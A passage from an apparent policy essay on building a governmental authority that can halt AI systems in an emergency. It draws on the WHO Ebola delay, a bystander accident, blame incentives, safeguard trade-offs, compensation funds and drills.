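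The California judgment also shows why the officer should record the reasons in the order itself. Lin could compare the government's explanation with its earlier statements because officials had made so many in public. A more discreet official could have retaliated without leaving such evidence. A memo written before the action would at least have prevented officials from choosing their reasons afterwards.

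The Pentagon reviewed its own designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and reaffirmed it in early June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. Anthropic complained that it should have been told sooner. Someone other than the officer who ordered a halt should therefore hear the affected company's objections.

### WHO's delay over Ebola

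An official who fails to act can do more harm than one who misuses a power. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014. That month, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the spread of cases was unprecedented, and in June it said the outbreak was out of control. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days after announcing the outbreak. By then nearly 1,000 people had died, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

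Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June. Some feared that the affected countries would see it as a hostile act, or that it would harm their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO denied that politics had driven its decisions. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded in July 2015 that the delays were "significant and unjustifiable".

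Nobody can say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. Reported cases had fallen for a time in the spring, which made the outbreak seem to be ending. WHO had also cut its budget for responding to epidemics, and a declaration does not send doctors or build clinics. Still, cases were growing rapidly while officials waited, and governments and aid agencies greatly increased their help after August.

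Better detection alone would not have solved the problem, because the Director-General already had access to the reports and the power to act. A panel convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine recommended moving the power to declare emergencies to a standing committee with political protection and open proceedings. But a committee can be less willing to act than one official, even if it is more independent. In 2022, a majority of WHO's expert committee twice opposed declaring mpox an emergency.

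### The escalator button

People may also fail to act when everyone has the power to. Perez describes an accident at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, on 27 February 2026. Shortly before five in the morning, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and the steps caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, passengers went by without pressing the marked stop button beside him. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. An employee stopped the escalator at 5.21, and the man died ten days later.

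This was unusual. Perez cites research on camera footage of public conflicts, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases. Passengers may not have noticed the button or understood how serious the accident was. They may also have assumed that someone else would deal with it.

The same assumption could undermine a group of emergency officers. In the earlier comparison, any one of three officers could order a halt, and each recognized 90% of real dangers, so together they responded to 99.9%. If each officer left the decision to the other two so often that he or she acted on only 40% of real dangers, the group would respond to about 78% (1 − 0.6³), less than the 90% for one officer who feels responsible. Each alarm should therefore go to a named person, who must either order a halt or record a refusal. If that person does neither within 30 minutes, the alarm should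 pass to a deputy.

### How blame shapes the decision

An officer who orders a halt over a false alarm faces an angry company the same day. If the officer ignores an alarm, usually no disaster follows, and even if one does, the public may never learn about the warning. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

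Let *F* be the blame for a false halt, *M* the blame for a missed one, and *d* the probability that the public learns the officer had a warning. As before, *p* is the probability that the danger is real. An officer who only wants to avoid blame orders a halt when *p* × *d* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently, when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *d* × *M*).

If a missed halt brings ten times as much blame as a false one, but the public hears of the warning only 20% of the time, the officer waits until the danger is 33% likely, even though a six-hour halt in the earlier example was worthwhile at 1.5%. A permanent log that reviewers always read would raise *d* to 1 and lower the officer's threshold to about 9%. If legal protection and public support also cut the blame for an honest false halt to a tenth, the threshold would fall to about 1%. Removing all blame for false halts would go too far, since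 the officer would then halt on any alarm.

The evidence is consistent with officials thinking this way. In a study of 79 countries, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments facing terrorist attacks were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, supposedly because they expected a declaration to be unpopular. Critics accused WHO of overreacting to influenza a few years before it hesitated over Ebola. Many observers have linked the two, but nobody can be sure how much the criticism influenced the later decision.

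### Safeguards and their side effects

Most protections against misuse make a halt slower or harder to order. The full body can adjust each of them to reduce this cost.

| Safeguard | Misuse it limits | How it could cause a missed halt | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee must consent to a second order against the same firm within 30 days | Repeated orders | An attacker provokes a small halt, then strikes | Keep the committee on call after every halt |
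| Officials with ties to the developer or its rivals stand aside | Favouritism | Too few people remain to vote | Train deputies without such ties |
| The order states its reasons, and the public sees them within a week | Punishment of critics | The officer delays to perfect the wording | Use a one-page form and add details later |
| Staff and their families may not trade AI or chip shares | Trading on advance knowledge | Experts refuse the job | Allow diversified funds |
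| An extension needs evidence from a second source | Planted evidence | Only the victim has logs | Accept one source for the first six hours |
| Officials log every request to stop, and a company may insist on an order | Halts without an order | A company waits for paperwork | Let the officer give the order by phone and confirm it in writing within an hour |

Recusals can cause a small committee to miss more real dangers. The five-member committee in the earlier example halted 99.1% of them. If two members stand aside and nobody replaces them, the other three must all agree, and the committee halts only 73%. AI safety is a small field in which many experts have worked for or advised a large developer, so the committee would often need its deputies.

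The Federal Reserve's trading rules are a recent model for the trading ban. In 2021 two regional Fed presidents retired early amid criticism of trades they had made in 2020, while the Fed was supporting the markets. The Fed then barred its senior officials from buying individual shares and required 45 days' notice for most other trades. An AI halt authority should apply similar rules to everyone who receives alarms, including investigators and the staff of co-signing institutions.

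A single panel of judges with technical advisers should hear every challenge to a halt, so that officials who lose under one law cannot try again under another. The panel also needs a deadline, which the court named in the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. It is less clear whether the panel should be able to end a halt early. In the earlier schedule, five false halts out of about 50 lasted until hour 96. Ending each of them at hour 48 would save about $1.4 billion in total. But the same judges would also hear challenges to about nine justified halts, each averting a $10 billion loss. If they wrongly ended more than about 1.5% of the justified halts, the losses would outweigh the savings.

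That calculation leaves out the value of deterring misuse. The panel could keep most of that value by ending a halt early only if the officer had no legal power to order it or acted in bad faith. It could leave the technical judgement to the committee and decide on compensation later.

Compensation has a precedent in food safety. In May 2011, German officials blamed Spanish cucumbers for an E. coli outbreak that eventually killed more than 50 people. Investigators later traced the outbreak to sprouts, and the European Union paid vegetable growers about €227 million. An AI officer could likewise correctly identify an attack but blame the wrong party's system.

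If the payments came from the officer's own budget, the officer would have a reason not to order halts. A fund financed by a levy on all large developers would avoid this. In the earlier schedule, false halts cost about $4.2 billion in lost revenue for every 1,000 alarms, or about $50 million a year at one alarm a month. That is 0.1% of the example firm's revenue. To discourage carelessness, the fund should not pay a developer that hid its logs, reported late or negligently caused the alarm.

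Legal protection should cover officers who honestly decide against a halt as well as those who honestly order one. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for reassuring residents of L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake. An appeals court cleared the scientists two years later. If officers risked prison for failing to order a necessary halt but faced no penalty for ordering an unnecessary one, their safest choice would be to order a halt every time. The protection should not cover bribery, insider trading or statements the officer knew were false.

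Drills are the best way to find an officer who would never act. If there is one alarm a month and each has a 1% chance of being real, an officer has about a 55% chance of serving a five-year term without facing a real danger. An officer who refused every alarm during such a term would leave with a perfect record. If realistic test alarms were mixed with ordinary ones, reviewers could see how often the officer recognizes a danger and how quickly an order reaches the operators.

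A drill can also trigger a real alert or halt by mistake. On 13 January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The recorded exercise message had included the words "this is not a drill". The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had not prepared one. Test orders for an AI halt should therefore use a key that working chips reject, and the officer should have a cancellation ready before the exercise begins.
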